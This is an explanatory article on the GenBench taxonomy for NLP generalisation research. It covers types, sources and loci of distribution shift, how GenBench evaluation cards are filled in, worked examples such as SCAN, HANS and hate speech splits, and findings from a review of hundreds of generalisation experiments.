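Under GenBench's definitions, a change of this kind is normally a full shift. Suppose a bad update raises the share of negative software reviews from 30% to 70%, but unhappy and happy customers each choose between the two texts in the same proportions as before. "It doesn't run" then rises from 30% to about 67% of reviews, so p(x) changes. The share of "love it" reviews that are negative rises from 2% to about 10%, because more of the people who write it are being sarcastic, so p(y|x) also changes.

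GenBench uses "label shift" for what is usually called "concept shift", as Hupkes and colleagues mention. A table in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists label shift and concept shift separately, using "label shift" in Lipton and colleagues' sense. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) includes brand names among its examples of concept shift. Jumbo is the name of different supermarket chains in Chile and the Netherlands, so the correct answer to a question about Jumbo depends on the country.

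In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues had already complained that researchers used different names for the same idea and defined covariate shift in conflicting ways. They proposed definitions that depend on the direction of cause between input and output. In fraud detection, a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so the input causes the output. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so the output causes the input. They use "covariate shift" only where the input causes the output, and "prior probability shift" for a change in p(y) where the output causes the input. GenBench does not make this distinction.

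Moreno-Torres and colleagues also rank the shifts by difficulty, calling concept shift the hardest that researchers had tackled and a change in both factors impossible to solve at the time. Hupkes and colleagues are more hopeful about full shifts, because a full shift need not give the same input two different outputs. For example, a model trained on English text and tested on German text gets new inputs with new outputs, but nothing in the German contradicts what it learned from the English.

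### Assumed shifts

Hupkes and colleagues mark a shift as covariate, label or full if a study's authors considered how their datasets differ and either checked the difference or could rely on earlier research. Following the common assumption that a change of domain is a covariate shift counts as relying on earlier research. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that a change of domain often changes some correct outputs too, but as long as the task is the same, they mark it as covariate unless the study specifies otherwise.

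By this rule, a study that moves a classifier from software reviews to mascara reviews would normally count as a covariate shift, although in the worked example the classifier does worse only because of the change of meaning. Checking the assumption that p(y|x) stays the same requires labelled examples from the new domain, as *Domain Divergences* (2020) notes. Unlabelled mascara reviews would show how often "it doesn't run" occurs, but not whether the writers were pleased.

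Hupkes and colleagues call a shift assumed when researchers say that their test data differ from the training data but neither check this nor base it on earlier work. In some of these studies, the difference is plausible from general knowledge of language. In others, the researchers couldn't look at the training data. This happened with some tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, because the models' developers had not published their training data. In yet others, the researchers had the data but did not analyse them in depth. The GenBench team writes on its website that it hopes the category will be temporary.

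### How the difference arose

To describe where a shift comes from, Hupkes and colleagues imagine a single pool, the base distribution, that contains all the data in an experiment. Each item in the pool has an input, an output and a property τ (the Greek letter tau), which is whatever the researchers want to test generalisation over. A yes-or-no rule f then decides from τ where an item goes:

p(x_train, y_train) = p(x_base, y_base | f_train(τ) = true)

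The training data are the items in the pool that satisfy the training rule. Similar rules define the test data and, if the model is pretrained, the pretraining data. In Lake and Baroni's length experiment, τ is the number of actions in a command. Commands with fewer actions satisfy the training rule, and those with more satisfy the test rule.

The property can be visible in the text, like its length, or invisible, like the date someone wrote it. It can also depend on the model, like how quickly the model learned an item during training. In some experiments, researchers can only work out τ for the whole pool at once. For example, they might look for the split that makes the combinations of words in training and test differ as much as possible, so whether an item belongs in the test set depends on all the other items.

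The four categories on the shift source axis differ in how much of this researchers control. In a naturally occurring shift, they control neither the pool nor the rule. They take two existing kinds of text, and τ stands for whatever differs between them. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) shows how hard it can be to identify those differences. It tested models built for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, on questions about text from Reddit. The models lost an average of 14.0 points on a 100-point scale.

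The researchers then tried to explain the loss by one property at a time. One property was how much the grammar of a question differs from the grammar of the sentence that answers it. They took each model's SQuAD scores at each level of difference and reweighted them by how common that level was in the Reddit questions, as in the covariate shift calculation in the worked example. This predicted a loss of only 1.9 points. The kind of reasoning a question requires also explained little of the loss.

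Researchers have more control when they partition natural data, because they choose how to divide the texts, though they don't change the texts themselves. Raunak and colleagues (2020), for example, divided existing collections of translated sentences so that the longer ones were in the test set. The training and test data may then differ in more than length, since long sentences in a natural collection may also come from different sources or cover different topics.

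In a generated shift, either the training data or the test data is natural, and researchers design the other. Usually they design the test data, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS. Other researchers have people or programs write examples meant to fool a model. Designing the training data instead is less common.

When all the data are generated, researchers control both the pool and the rule, as in SCAN and an experiment in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026). The experiment used TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-4, because the researchers did not expect it to contain typos. They trained a small model on it from scratch, then put one typo each into a chosen percentage of the words in the test stories. They could control the size of the shift by changing this percentage. The typos did not change how the text was divided into units, because they kept each word the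 same length and the model read one character at a time. The researchers built this small setting because it is hard to say which data are out-of-distribution for a model that has learned from huge amounts of text.

More control over the difference between training and test data makes it easier to identify what caused a failure, but it usually makes the test texts less like those people give to models. Most of the loss on the Reddit test is unexplained, though the test is close to real use. The typo experiment has a known cause but uses artificial stories.

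### Between which stages the data differ

The shift locus axis divides model building into three stages: pretraining, training (which may be finetuning) and testing. One of these stages is empty if a model has only one training stage or if researchers prompt a pretrained model without training it further.

Hupkes and colleagues distinguish five loci:

| Locus | Where the data differ | What the test can judge | Example |
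|---|---|---|---|
| Train–test | Between the only training stage and the test | A particular model, or the way of training it | Small networks that learn short SCAN commands and face long ones |
| Finetune train–test | Between finetuning and the test | Usually the way of finetuning | BERT, finetuned on MNLI and tested on HANS |
| Pretrain–train | Between pretraining and later training, with an i.i.d. test at the end | The way of pretraining | A model pretrained on general text, finetuned on film reviews and tested on a random split of them |
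| Pretrain–test | Between pretraining and the test, usually with no training in between | The pretrained model | A model that answers HANS questions from a prompt alone |
| Multiple | Both before and after finetuning | Every stage | Several differently pretrained models, all finetuned on software reviews and tested on mascara reviews |

Researchers who test only one trained model can't tell whether another model trained in the same way would do as well. To judge a training method, they need to train several models, as Lake and Baroni did.

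Tests with a pretrain–train locus are easy to overrate. A good score after finetuning is evidence that pretraining helped with the new task, but the final test uses a random split, so the score has the same weakness as BERT's score on MNLI.

An experiment with multiple loci always involves more than one shift. In their review of earlier studies, Hupkes and colleagues put all such experiments into one category, multiple shifts, whatever the individual shifts were, but a GenBench card lets authors record each shift separately.

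The choice of locus also depends on which shift the researchers investigate. BERT's pretraining text differs from both MNLI and HANS, so the HANS experiment also has a shift between pretraining and finetuning. Its locus is still finetune train–test as long as the researchers only examine the shift between MNLI and HANS.

The same test data can have a different locus when used with a different model. McCoy and colleagues could trace BERT's failure on HANS to the finetuning data because they could inspect and change those data. Min and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with the same test but could not inspect or change the model's training data. GPT-4o also fits the three stages poorly, because OpenAI trained it in further stages after pretraining. Hupkes and colleagues noticed in 2022 that studies increasingly involved more than three sets of data, and they write that the taxonomy can include additional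 stages.

### Can researchers measure a shift?

The definitions of the shift types assume that p(x) and p(y|x) are known, as they are in the worked example because it has only two texts. Real texts are so varied that most inputs of any length occur only once, so researchers cannot count how often each input occurs or how often each output is correct for it. Hupkes and colleagues concede that it is usually impossible to estimate how far two natural distributions differ. They add that some might argue that training and test data virtually always have different distributions. In that case there would be no i.i.d. tests, and no one could check what the categories describe.

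They reply that this observation doesn't help anyone sort experiments. They aimed for distinctions that are useful even where the true differences are unknown. Training on film reviews and testing on restaurant reviews is clearly different, in a useful way, from randomly splitting one set of film reviews, whether or not anyone can calculate the two distributions.

The objection is stronger for the distinction between covariate and label shift. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the correct outputs for the same input in both datasets. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that this comparison is not well defined if some test inputs can never occur in training, because p(y|x) in the training data has no definite value for those inputs. Researchers can classify HANS as a covariate shift only because they know that "entails" means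 the same in both datasets, which they could not have established from the data alone. The mark on the shift type axis is therefore often a judgement about the task, and the reply by Hupkes and colleagues is strongest if readers treat the mark as one.

Chen and Xia propose a substitute that researchers can estimate. They find the way of moving the training inputs onto the test inputs that has the smallest total penalty, where longer moves are penalised more. This total, with a small adjustment that makes the solution unique, is their measure of covariate shift. The same step pairs each training input with test inputs close to it. Their measure of concept shift is the average difference between the correct outputs within each pair.

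Without the adjustment, each text in the worked example of label shift pairs with itself, because the mix of texts is the same in both datasets. "Love it" contributes nothing, and "it doesn't run" contributes 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.27, which matches the loss of 27 points. For real text, the result would depend on how researchers define the distance between two inputs. Chen and Xia tested their method on a task about enzymes and on two sets of images.

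Neither the taxonomy nor the card records the size of a shift, even when its type is clear. Hupkes and colleagues list this as a limitation. They write that the distance between two distributions may greatly affect how hard a test is, and that adding a measure of it in future would help.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) names Hupkes and colleagues among the researchers who assumed shifts instead of measuring them. Seegmiller and Preum used prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, and sorted them by time, type of user (such as early and frequent users) and place. They finetuned three small models on the prompts and answers from one period, group or place and tested them on prompts from another. For comparison, they finetuned the same models on data that included the test period,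 or came from the same group or place as the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which model had given the better answer.

The size of each shift was measured with a score called MAUVE, which is near 1 when two collections of text are alike and near 0 when they are very different. Random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96 on average.

| What differed | Similarity (MAUVE) | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won |
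|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

In the time comparisons, the shift and the losses both grew with the gap between training and test data. Across the three kinds of difference, though, the size of the shift was a poor predictor of losses. Prompts differed least between types of user, but the shifted models lost as often in those comparisons as in the comparisons between places.

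The design of the comparison may be part of the explanation. For the time shift, the comparison model was trained on all prompts up to the test period, including the earlier ones used to train the shifted model, so the two models shared more training data. The answers may also matter. Seegmiller and Preum describe the shift as covariate, but the answers in the training data came from several OpenAI models. If different types of user tended to use different models, the target answers changed along with the prompts.

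Accuracy can also fall because the new texts are harder, and not because of the shift. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) separates the two causes with a third score, from a model trained and tested on the new domain. In the worked example, a classifier trained on the mascara reviews of the full shift would learn that "it doesn't run" is praise and score 97.7% on them. Mascara reviews are therefore no harder than software reviews, and the whole gap between 97.7% and 88.7% comes from training on reviews of a different product.

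The same researchers measured how much the vocabulary of two domains differs and compared this with the drops in performance. The two were more strongly related for finetuned models than for models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, and the finetuned models had larger average drops. But differences in how hard the domains were also contributed to the drops. A GenBench card has no place for the size of a shift or for the score of a model trained on the new domain, so authors have to report both elsewhere in their papers.

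## What does an evaluation card record, and how is one filled in?

A GenBench card is a table with a row for each of the five axes and a box for each category. Authors pick a symbol for each generalisation experiment in their paper and put it in the boxes that describe that experiment. Hupkes and colleagues compare the card to model cards and datasheets, which are standard summaries of models and datasets. They hope that readers will quickly see how extensively a paper tests generalisation, and that authors will think about their motives and state them.

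The card below records four experiments. The circle (●) stands for Lake and Baroni's tests on SCAN, and the square (■) for McCoy and colleagues' test of BERT on HANS. The triangle (▲) is an example that Hupkes and colleagues made up, in which several models transfer a task from one language to another. The diamond (◆) stands for Min and colleagues' test of GPT-4o on HANS.

| Axis | Boxes | | | | | |
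|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical ▲ ◆ | Cognitive ● | Intrinsic ■ | Fairness | | |
| Type of generalisation | Compositional ● | Structural | Cross-task | Cross-language ▲ | Cross-domain | Robustness ■ ◆ |
| Type of shift | Covariate ● ■ ▲ | Label ▲ | Full | Assumed ◆ | | |
| Source of shift | Naturally occurring ▲ | Partitioned natural | Generated shift ■ ◆ | Fully generated ● | | |
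| Locus of shift | Train–test ● | Finetune train–test ■ ▲ | Pretrain–train ▲ | Pretrain–test ◆ | | |

The taxonomy also has the categories "multiple shifts" and "multiple loci", but the card has no boxes for them. Instead, authors put the same symbol in two boxes of a row, as with the triangle. The card also has no box for an i.i.d. test, because such a test involves no shift.

### The web form and the decision diagram

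Authors can generate a card with a form on GenBench's website. They tick the categories for each experiment in a separate block, adding blocks as needed, and choose whether the card is one or two columns wide. The form outputs the card in LaTeX, which most NLP researchers use to write their papers, and authors can paste it into an appendix.

Hupkes and colleagues include a sample card filled in for one experiment. The ticked boxes include practical motivation, generalisation across domains, label shift and a train–test locus. A classifier that learns from software reviews and is tested on mascara reviews could get these marks, but only if the researchers were investigating phrases whose meaning changes between the two products, such as "it doesn't run". If they only wanted to know how well the classifier copes with another product, the usual mark would be covariate shift. The marks describe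 what the researchers investigated, so two teams with the same data can fill in different cards.

Hupkes and colleagues drew a decision diagram for choosing the categories, which also shows where in a paper to find the necessary information. They made it to classify other people's experiments for their own review. If a paper addresses two generalisation questions, for example one about new domains and one about new tasks, the reader goes through the diagram twice. Hupkes and colleagues warn that it simplifies the taxonomy, and GenBench keeps a page answering questions that came up while people were using it. Several of those answers determine which categories are marked in the examples that follow.

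### Small networks on SCAN

Lake and Baroni asked whether networks can recombine familiar words as people do, so the motivation is cognitive. The type is compositional because the networks must turn new combinations of words into the right actions. The shift is covariate because the training and test data differ only in which commands they contain, and the correct output for a command such as "jump twice" does not change. The source is fully generated because a small set of rules produced every command and the researchers decided how to split them into training and test sets. The locus is train–test because the networks were trained from scratch on SCAN alone.

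These five marks apply to the long-command test, the "jump" test and the "turn left" test. In their review, Hupkes and colleagues made separate entries only for experiments that differ on at least one axis, so under that rule one circle covers all three tests, although the best networks' scores on them ranged from 1.2% to 90.3%.

The card also has no place for the random split of SCAN, which showed that the networks could learn the commands at all.

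A benchmark's card can change with the experiment. For example, Fu and Liu finetuned pretrained models on SCAN's long commands to find out which training method works best. The type, shift type and source stay the same, but the motivation becomes practical and the locus becomes finetune train–test.

### BERT on HANS

McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT had learned to judge entailment or had only picked up a shortcut, so their motivation was intrinsic. The type is robustness because the shortcut came from accidental patterns in MNLI. The shift is covariate because "entails" means the same in both datasets. HANS has two labels and MNLI has three, but "non-entailment" in HANS simply combines MNLI's "neutral" and "contradiction".

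The source is a generated shift, because McCoy and colleagues designed the test sentences. MNLI counts as natural here, although crowd workers wrote its hypotheses on request. The locus is finetune train–test, because BERT was already pretrained when they finetuned it on MNLI. A network trained on MNLI from scratch would get the train–test mark.

Two other differences in BERT's training don't appear on the card. In pretraining, BERT learned to fill in words that its developers had hidden, so its inputs contained placeholders that MNLI sentences don't have. GenBench acknowledges that this is strictly a covariate shift but does not mark it. If it did, every study of a model pretrained this way would get the mark, which would then no longer pick out studies in which the texts themselves differ.

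Finetuning also gives BERT new parameters for MNLI's three labels. GenBench treats this as a label shift between pretraining and finetuning, because new parameters almost always learn new labels. But McCoy and colleagues were not investigating that shift, so the square has only one mark in each row.

One of their follow-up experiments is hard to classify on the card. They retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates and tested it on templates they had left out. A generated shift needs one side of the shift to be wholly natural, and fully generated data must not include a natural collection such as MNLI. The new training set mixed natural and generated pairs, so neither category fits. Generated shift is probably closer, because most of the training pairs still came from MNLI.

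### Transfer from one language to another

Hupkes and colleagues use the triangle to show how a single experiment can have two shifts. Researchers finetune several pretrained models on a task in one language and test them in another. For example, the task might be judging whether product reviews are positive, with English reviews for finetuning and Japanese reviews for testing.

The type is cross-language. The shift between finetuning and testing is covariate, because the texts change but a satisfied customer's review counts as positive in either language. If the models had to predict the next word instead, the outputs would also be in Japanese, and the shift would be full.

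Because the researchers compare several pretrained models, they also test how useful each model's pretraining is for the new task. This adds a second locus, pretrain–train. The shift there is a label shift, because the models learned to predict words in pretraining and must now choose between "positive" and "negative". The triangle therefore appears twice in the shift type row and twice in the locus row.

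The label mark is easy to justify if finetuning adds new parameters for the two labels. Some models, such as Google's T5, answer every task in words and need no new parameters. GenBench says there may still be a label shift in that case, but that researchers have to check, for example by making sure that the pretraining text contained no questions in the form of the task.

The remaining marks depend on the details of the study. The motivation is practical if a company wants to choose a model for its Japanese customers, and fairness if the researchers worry that speakers of some languages get worse tools than others. GenBench allows only one motivation per experiment, so a team with both aims has to pick the main one.

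If both sets of reviews come from real shops, the source is naturally occurring. Removing damaged or duplicate reviews doesn't change this. But if the researchers removed every review containing a negation to test how the models handle negation, the source would be partitioned natural data.

### A closed model on a public benchmark

Min and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with the HANS sentence pairs, with and without a graph of each sentence's meaning. They wanted to know whether the graphs would improve the model's answers, so the motivation is practical. The locus is pretrain–test because they did no training of their own. This is only the closest option, because the card has none for GPT-4o's later training stages.

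The other marks are less certain because Min and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4o's training data. HANS counts as a covariate shift for BERT because of how it differs from MNLI, but the shift type for GPT-4o has to be assumed, since no one outside OpenAI knows how HANS differs from the data GPT-4o was trained on.

The shift source is "generated" if most of GPT-4o's training text is natural, which is plausible. Robustness fits as the type in that McCoy and colleagues built HANS to expose a shortcut, but they found that shortcut in MNLI. We don't know whether GPT-4o's training data favour it too.

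HANS has also been public since 2019, so GPT-4o may have seen the test pairs themselves. In that case there might be no shift, and none of the four boxes in the shift type row would be correct.

### A published card for hate speech detection

Hupkes and colleagues invented the triangle, and the other marks so far come from applying their rules to studies that came without a card. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, in the proceedings of the first GenBench workshop (2023), is a good case to check because Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) filled in the card themselves. Dankers also co-wrote the taxonomy, so a misunderstanding of the categories is unlikely.

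Züfle and colleagues wanted a harder test for programs that detect hate speech without collecting new posts, so they used two existing datasets. One has 22,317 comments from Reddit, labelled as hateful or not. The other, HateXplain, has 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab, labelled as hateful, offensive or normal.

They first finetuned a pretrained model on one of the datasets. They then clustered the posts using the model's internal representation of each one, a list of numbers that is close to those of other posts the model represents similarly. In the harder of their two methods, they put the most isolated cluster in the test set, then added its nearest neighbours until the test set had a tenth of the posts. The proportions of the labels are the same in training and test. Finally, they finetuned models on the remaining posts and tested them on the held-out posts.

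The results are F1 scores, which fall both when a model misses hateful posts and when it flags harmless ones. On random splits of the Reddit data, all four models scored about 82. On the new splits, they mostly scored between 0 and 25. On HateXplain, the scores fell from 60–66 to the level of random guessing or below.

On HateXplain posts that Züfle and colleagues had set aside at random beforehand, the models did about as well as models trained in the usual way, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. The splits were also hard for models other than the one whose representations were used to create them.

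The card in their appendix has one mark per row: intrinsic, robustness, covariate, partitioned natural and finetune train–test. A short paragraph after the card gives the reasons for these marks.

The intrinsic mark is reasonable, though debatable because the paper opens with the need for detectors that work on real social media, which sounds practical. Züfle and colleagues write that their splits probably underestimate real-world performance and advise against treating them as representative of it, so someone who needs to know how well a detector will work on a particular website would learn little from the scores.

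Robustness also fits, though less well than it does for HANS. McCoy and colleagues could name the shortcut that BERT had learned, but Züfle and colleagues looked for a visible property of the posts that would explain the failures and found none that clearly did so for both datasets.

They did rule out one alternative. HateXplain mixes posts from two platforms, and if the method had simply put Gab posts in the test set, the type would have been cross-domain. But changes in the platform mix were almost unrelated to the size of the drop (a correlation of 0.05). The drop was somewhat larger when the training data lacked posts with certain kinds of hate keyword, with correlations of 0.47 on Reddit and 0.32 on HateXplain. The failures may therefore come partly from differences in topic, which many researchers would call differences of domain.

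Züfle and colleagues are right to mark the shift as covariate, but their reason, that they re-split existing data, is incomplete because re-splitting can change the task. For example, "love it" might be sincere in most reviews and sarcastic in a few. If researchers put all the sarcastic cases in the test set, the same text would be positive in training and negative in testing. The hate speech splits avoid this because they depend almost entirely on the model's representation of each post, and identical posts have the same representation. They use the labels only to keep the class proportions equal.

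The source is partitioned natural data, because people wrote the posts and the researchers only chose how to divide them. The creators of both datasets had selected posts by searching for hateful keywords, but for reasons unrelated to this experiment, so the posts still count as natural under GenBench's rule.

The locus is the hardest mark to judge. The finetuning and test posts differ, so finetune train–test is correct. But the four models, which include BERT and its successor RoBERTa, also differ in pretraining. One of them, HateBERT, is a version of BERT with extra pretraining on abusive Reddit posts. Hupkes and colleagues write that studies of a finetuning shift often also compare pretraining procedures, such as those of BERT and RoBERTa, and that such studies are marked as having multiple loci. By that rule, the hate speech card should have a second mark for pretrain–train with a label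 shift, like the triangle.

Züfle and colleagues could fairly reply that they weren't comparing the models' pretraining. They used four models to show that the splits are hard for more than one, and their conclusions are about the splits. So the same set of runs can have one locus or two, depending on what the researchers say they wanted to find out, and this is difficult to see from a card alone.

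### Two robustness results side by side

Both the hate speech splits and the GPT-4o experiment count as tests of robustness, and the cards show why their results don't conflict. A reader who knew only that word and the scores might conclude that one study found pretrained models very fragile and the other found them fairly robust.

| | Hate speech splits | GPT-4o on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Result | F1 of 0 to 25 on Reddit, against about 82 on random splits | 82% accuracy |
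| Shift type | Covariate | Assumed |
| Shift source | Partitioned natural | Generated shift |
| Shift locus | Finetune train–test | Pretrain–test |

The source of the test texts affects how far each result extends to other texts. Real people wrote the social media posts, although the split between training and test data is deliberately unfavourable. The HANS sentences come from 30 templates, so GPT-4o's score measures how it handles three shortcuts in simple English and is weak evidence about slang or sarcasm.

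The difference in locus affects what could explain each result. Züfle and colleagues controlled the finetuning data, and their models did well on randomly chosen posts, so they had good reason to blame the gap in the training data. A team with the same problem could try adding posts of the missing kind. Min and colleagues did not control GPT-4o's training data, so its 82% score may reflect an ability to judge entailment, exposure to HANS or something like it in training, or both.

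BERT's result on HANS lies between these two. It has the same marks as the hate speech splits in every row except the source. To find out whether artificial sentences exaggerate a model's weaknesses, someone could look for pairs of studies like this, although here the task also differs, and the card has no row for it.

### Which shift belongs to which stage

If each experiment gets one mark per row, there are 4 × 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,536 possible kinds of experiment. Some of these would be very odd. For example, researchers who generate all their data know how the training and test sets differ, so they should rarely need to mark the shift as assumed.

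The card is less precise when an experiment has two shifts. The triangle marks both covariate and label shift, and both the finetune train–test and pretrain–train loci, but the card doesn't show which shift occurs at which locus. Hupkes and colleagues explain in their text that the covariate shift is between finetuning and testing, and the label shift is between pretraining and finetuning.

The same marks in those two rows would fit an experiment with the opposite arrangement. For example, a classifier could learn from book reviews, train further on software reviews, and then be tested on mascara reviews that contain the same phrases in the same proportions as the software reviews. The change from books to software brings new texts, a covariate shift before the last stage of training. The change from software to mascara gives "it doesn't run" a new meaning, a label shift between training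 and testing.

Readers can often guess the right arrangement, because researchers seldom test a model directly under a label shift. Other combinations, such as covariate and full shift, are harder to work out because either shift could plausibly come first.

The card is even more ambiguous if the two shifts also differ in source. Each of the two loci could then go with either type and either source, so the same marks have four possible readings. Authors can prevent this by numbering their symbols or by adding a few sentences under the card, as Züfle and colleagues did to explain their reasons.

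### What the card leaves out

The card has no field for the task, the names of the datasets and models, the amount of data, the scores or the size of the shift. Hupkes and colleagues did record the task of every study in their review. GenBench also asks for it when authors submit a paper to the review's website, to track which tasks researchers choose over time.

These gaps can hide differences within a single paper. Züfle and colleagues also used a milder way of dividing the clusters, which chose clusters that added up to the right number of posts for each label, whether or not they lay close together. Scores on those splits fell less and varied more between attempts. Both methods have the same five marks, as do both datasets and all four models, so a reader needs the paper to find out which result the card describes.

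Authors also fill in their own cards. In the review, a second person checked the first person's labels, and a third decided when the two could not agree. Cards get no such check, though a paper's reviewers may notice mistakes. GenBench required a card in every paper submitted to its 2024 benchmarking task, but it told reviewers to assess those papers much like any others.

Having authors fill in their own cards makes sense for the motivation axis, since they know best why they ran an experiment. It is riskier for the shift type. An author who marks "assumed" is admitting that nobody checked how the data differ, while "covariate" looks more rigorous and is just as easy to tick. The card has no space for evidence supporting either choice.

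### Why the categories are coarse

Hupkes and colleagues chose broad categories because they wanted distinctions that matter in theory, that people can apply in practice, and that support conclusions about the field as a whole. Finer categories would have made this harder. Even with the broad categories, there are more than twice as many possible combinations of single marks as the 619 experiments they reviewed.

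Hupkes and colleagues use the pretrain–train locus to illustrate a drawback of broad categories. It includes both studies that pretrain a model on general text and then finetune it on quite different tasks, and studies in which the model continues the same task with texts from a new domain. The other axes capture part of this difference, but Hupkes and colleagues accept that it may sometimes help to separate the two kinds of study more explicitly.

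They also admit that how to categorise a study is sometimes debatable, either because its aims are unclear or because a distinction that is clear in theory is hard to apply to a real experiment. They expect the taxonomy to need new categories, or even new axes, as researchers find other ways of testing models.

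## What did sorting hundreds of studies by these categories show, and who uses the cards?

Hupkes and colleagues first used their categories to review published research and find out which kinds of generalisation NLP researchers often test and which they neglect. Their review is still the largest use of the taxonomy.

### How the team chose and labelled the papers

Hupkes and colleagues started with papers they knew from a preliminary reading of the literature, then searched the ACL Anthology for papers with "generalisation" or "generalise" in the title or abstract, in British or American spelling. Such papers had grown quickly in number and as a share of all NLP papers, and very few were older than 2018.

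Many of the papers that Hupkes and colleagues found were not about generalisation tests, and they removed these by hand. Some generalised a method, meaning that they extended it to more cases, and others tested their models only on random splits. The team also left out studies with more than one modality, such as text combined with images, because these involve more distributions and so more possible shifts. They excluded probing studies too, in which researchers examine a model's internal representations rather than its answers.

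The preprint covers 449 papers and 619 experiments. The journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), classifies over 700 experiments. The shares below come from the preprint and may differ somewhat in the larger set.

The preprint describes the 449 papers as coming from the ACL Anthology, but its list also includes papers from elsewhere, such as the one that introduced GPT-3. The collection therefore mixes search results with papers the team already considered important. It gives a good overview of the field, but percentages calculated from it are only approximate.

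The researchers who created the taxonomy labelled the papers themselves, with a second person checking each set of labels and a third settling disputes. They don't report how often the first two people agreed, which would be especially useful to know for motivation and shift type, where the right category is often debatable. A simple percentage wouldn't be enough, because people often agree by chance when one category is very common. Two people who each put a random 80% of experiments in the same category would still agree at least 64% of the time. Researchers normally correct for this with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with that expected by chance.

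Even that statistic would not be very informative here, because the second person checked labels instead of choosing them independently. People tend to accept an existing label if it seems reasonable. So we don't know whether another team would get the same shares from the same papers.

### Which tests researchers run

| Axis | Most common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical, by far | Fairness, 3% |
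| Type of generalisation | Cross-domain, more than 30% | Structural and cross-lingual |
| Type of shift | Covariate, the vast majority | Assumed, but rising |
| Source of shift | Naturally occurring, almost half | Fully generated, 11% |
| Locus of shift | Train–test and finetune train–test, together the majority | Pretrain–test and multiple loci, both rising |

Fairness was the main concern in only about 19 of the 619 experiments (three per cent), so the review provides very little evidence about how researchers test generalisation for that purpose.

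Hupkes and colleagues expected covariate shift to be common. Existing methods handle it better than the other shifts, and it can occur between any two stages of model building, whereas label and full shifts usually occur between pretraining and finetuning. But the covariate count is also high because they marked changes of domain as covariate by default, and cross-domain tests were the largest group. In some of those studies the correct outputs probably changed too, as with the software and mascara reviews. So the table shows how researchers usually describe their shifts, which may differ from what happened to the data.

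The share of assumed shifts surprised them more, and they consider its growth a step in the wrong direction. Most assumed shifts are between pretraining and testing, and researchers often know little about the pretraining data.

Some categories also tend to go together. Researchers mostly test compositional generalisation with fully generated data, as Lake and Baroni did with SCAN. They rarely use such data to test robustness or generalisation across languages and tasks. Structural generalisation is the only type for which they use all four sources of data. According to the GenBench results page, structural tests mostly have a cognitive motivation, and none of those in the review were about fairness. A structural test about fairness could, for example, measure whether a model masters the grammar of a minority dialect.

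Cross-task generalisation is the only type often tested between pretraining and a later stage. For the other types, researchers mostly look at the difference between the data from the last stage of training and the test data, even when they start with a pretrained model. Hupkes and colleagues want more studies that follow generalisation through every stage. They suspect there are few partly because comparing ways of pretraining takes a lot of computing power.

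Hupkes and colleagues also noticed that nearly all cognitively motivated studies train a model from scratch and then test it. Adults in psychology experiments, by contrast, arrive with a lifetime of experience that the experimenter can't control, much as a pretrained model comes with its training text. Hupkes and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers who test large language models could learn from experiments on people. However, a psychologist can be almost certain that a participant has never seen a newly invented word, which is harder to assume about a model. Researchers can sometimes check a model's past exposure by searching its pretraining text, which isn't possible with a person's memories.

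Training from scratch still makes sense for studying how children learn, as Yang and colleagues did, because a model pretrained on much of the web has been exposed to far more language than a child. The criticism applies better to studies that compare models with adult speakers.

### When the motive and the data don't match

More than 20% of the practically motivated studies used either fully generated data or natural data that the researchers had split artificially. Hupkes and colleagues see this as a mismatch, because it's doubtful how much such data can show about a model's performance in real use.

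Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose a company has two ways of training a translation system and wants to choose one. It tests both on ordinary sentences and on an artificial set of very long ones:

| | Ordinary sentences | Very long sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% correct | 40% correct |
| Method B | 88% correct | 60% correct |

A researcher who reports only the artificial test will recommend method B, which scores 20 points higher on it. But if only 2% of the sentences from the company's customers are very long, method A gets 89.0% of all sentences right and method B gets 87.4%. Method B is better only if more than about 9% of the sentences are very long. The artificial test can't show whether the company's share is that high, because the researcher decided how many long sentences to include.

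Another problem with fully generated data is that a method may do better on an artificial language for reasons unrelated to real text. The most frequent motivation for compositional tests was practical, but Hupkes and colleagues knew of little evidence that models that do well on these tests also do better on natural language tasks. A study that presents a higher SCAN score as practical progress relies on that link.

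Despite the mismatch, an artificial split can reveal a weakness that a random split hides, as the hate speech splits by Züfle and colleagues did, and it can help researchers find the cause. But the mismatch makes the score weaker evidence for recommending a particular model or method.

The 20% figure may even be too low, because it leaves out generated shifts. When researchers design the test data, as with HANS, they also decide how common the difficult cases will be, so the same objection applies. On the other hand, the team had to infer each study's main motive from its text. Researchers often mention practical benefits in an introduction, and some of the mismatches may come from that habit more than from a badly chosen experiment.

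### What the keyword search missed

A search for "generalise" finds only papers that use that word. Hupkes and colleagues point out that researchers who work on several languages often write about "transfer" instead. They also say their keywords weren't well suited to finding fairness studies. Cross-lingual and fairness research may therefore be more common than the review suggests.

The review may have missed many cross-lingual studies, because papers in this area often aren't framed as generalisation research. For this reason, the preprint has a separate appendix of multilingual benchmarks that researchers could use to test generalisation across languages. Hupkes and colleagues still think the low number of cross-lingual studies partly reflects the field's concentration on English, but the review alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

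Even if the search found only one in three fairness experiments but every experiment of other kinds, the true share of fairness experiments would still be below 9%. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that researchers had only recently begun to pay attention to the harm that models trained on large, uncontrolled collections of text can do, and that few had yet studied it as a question of generalisation.

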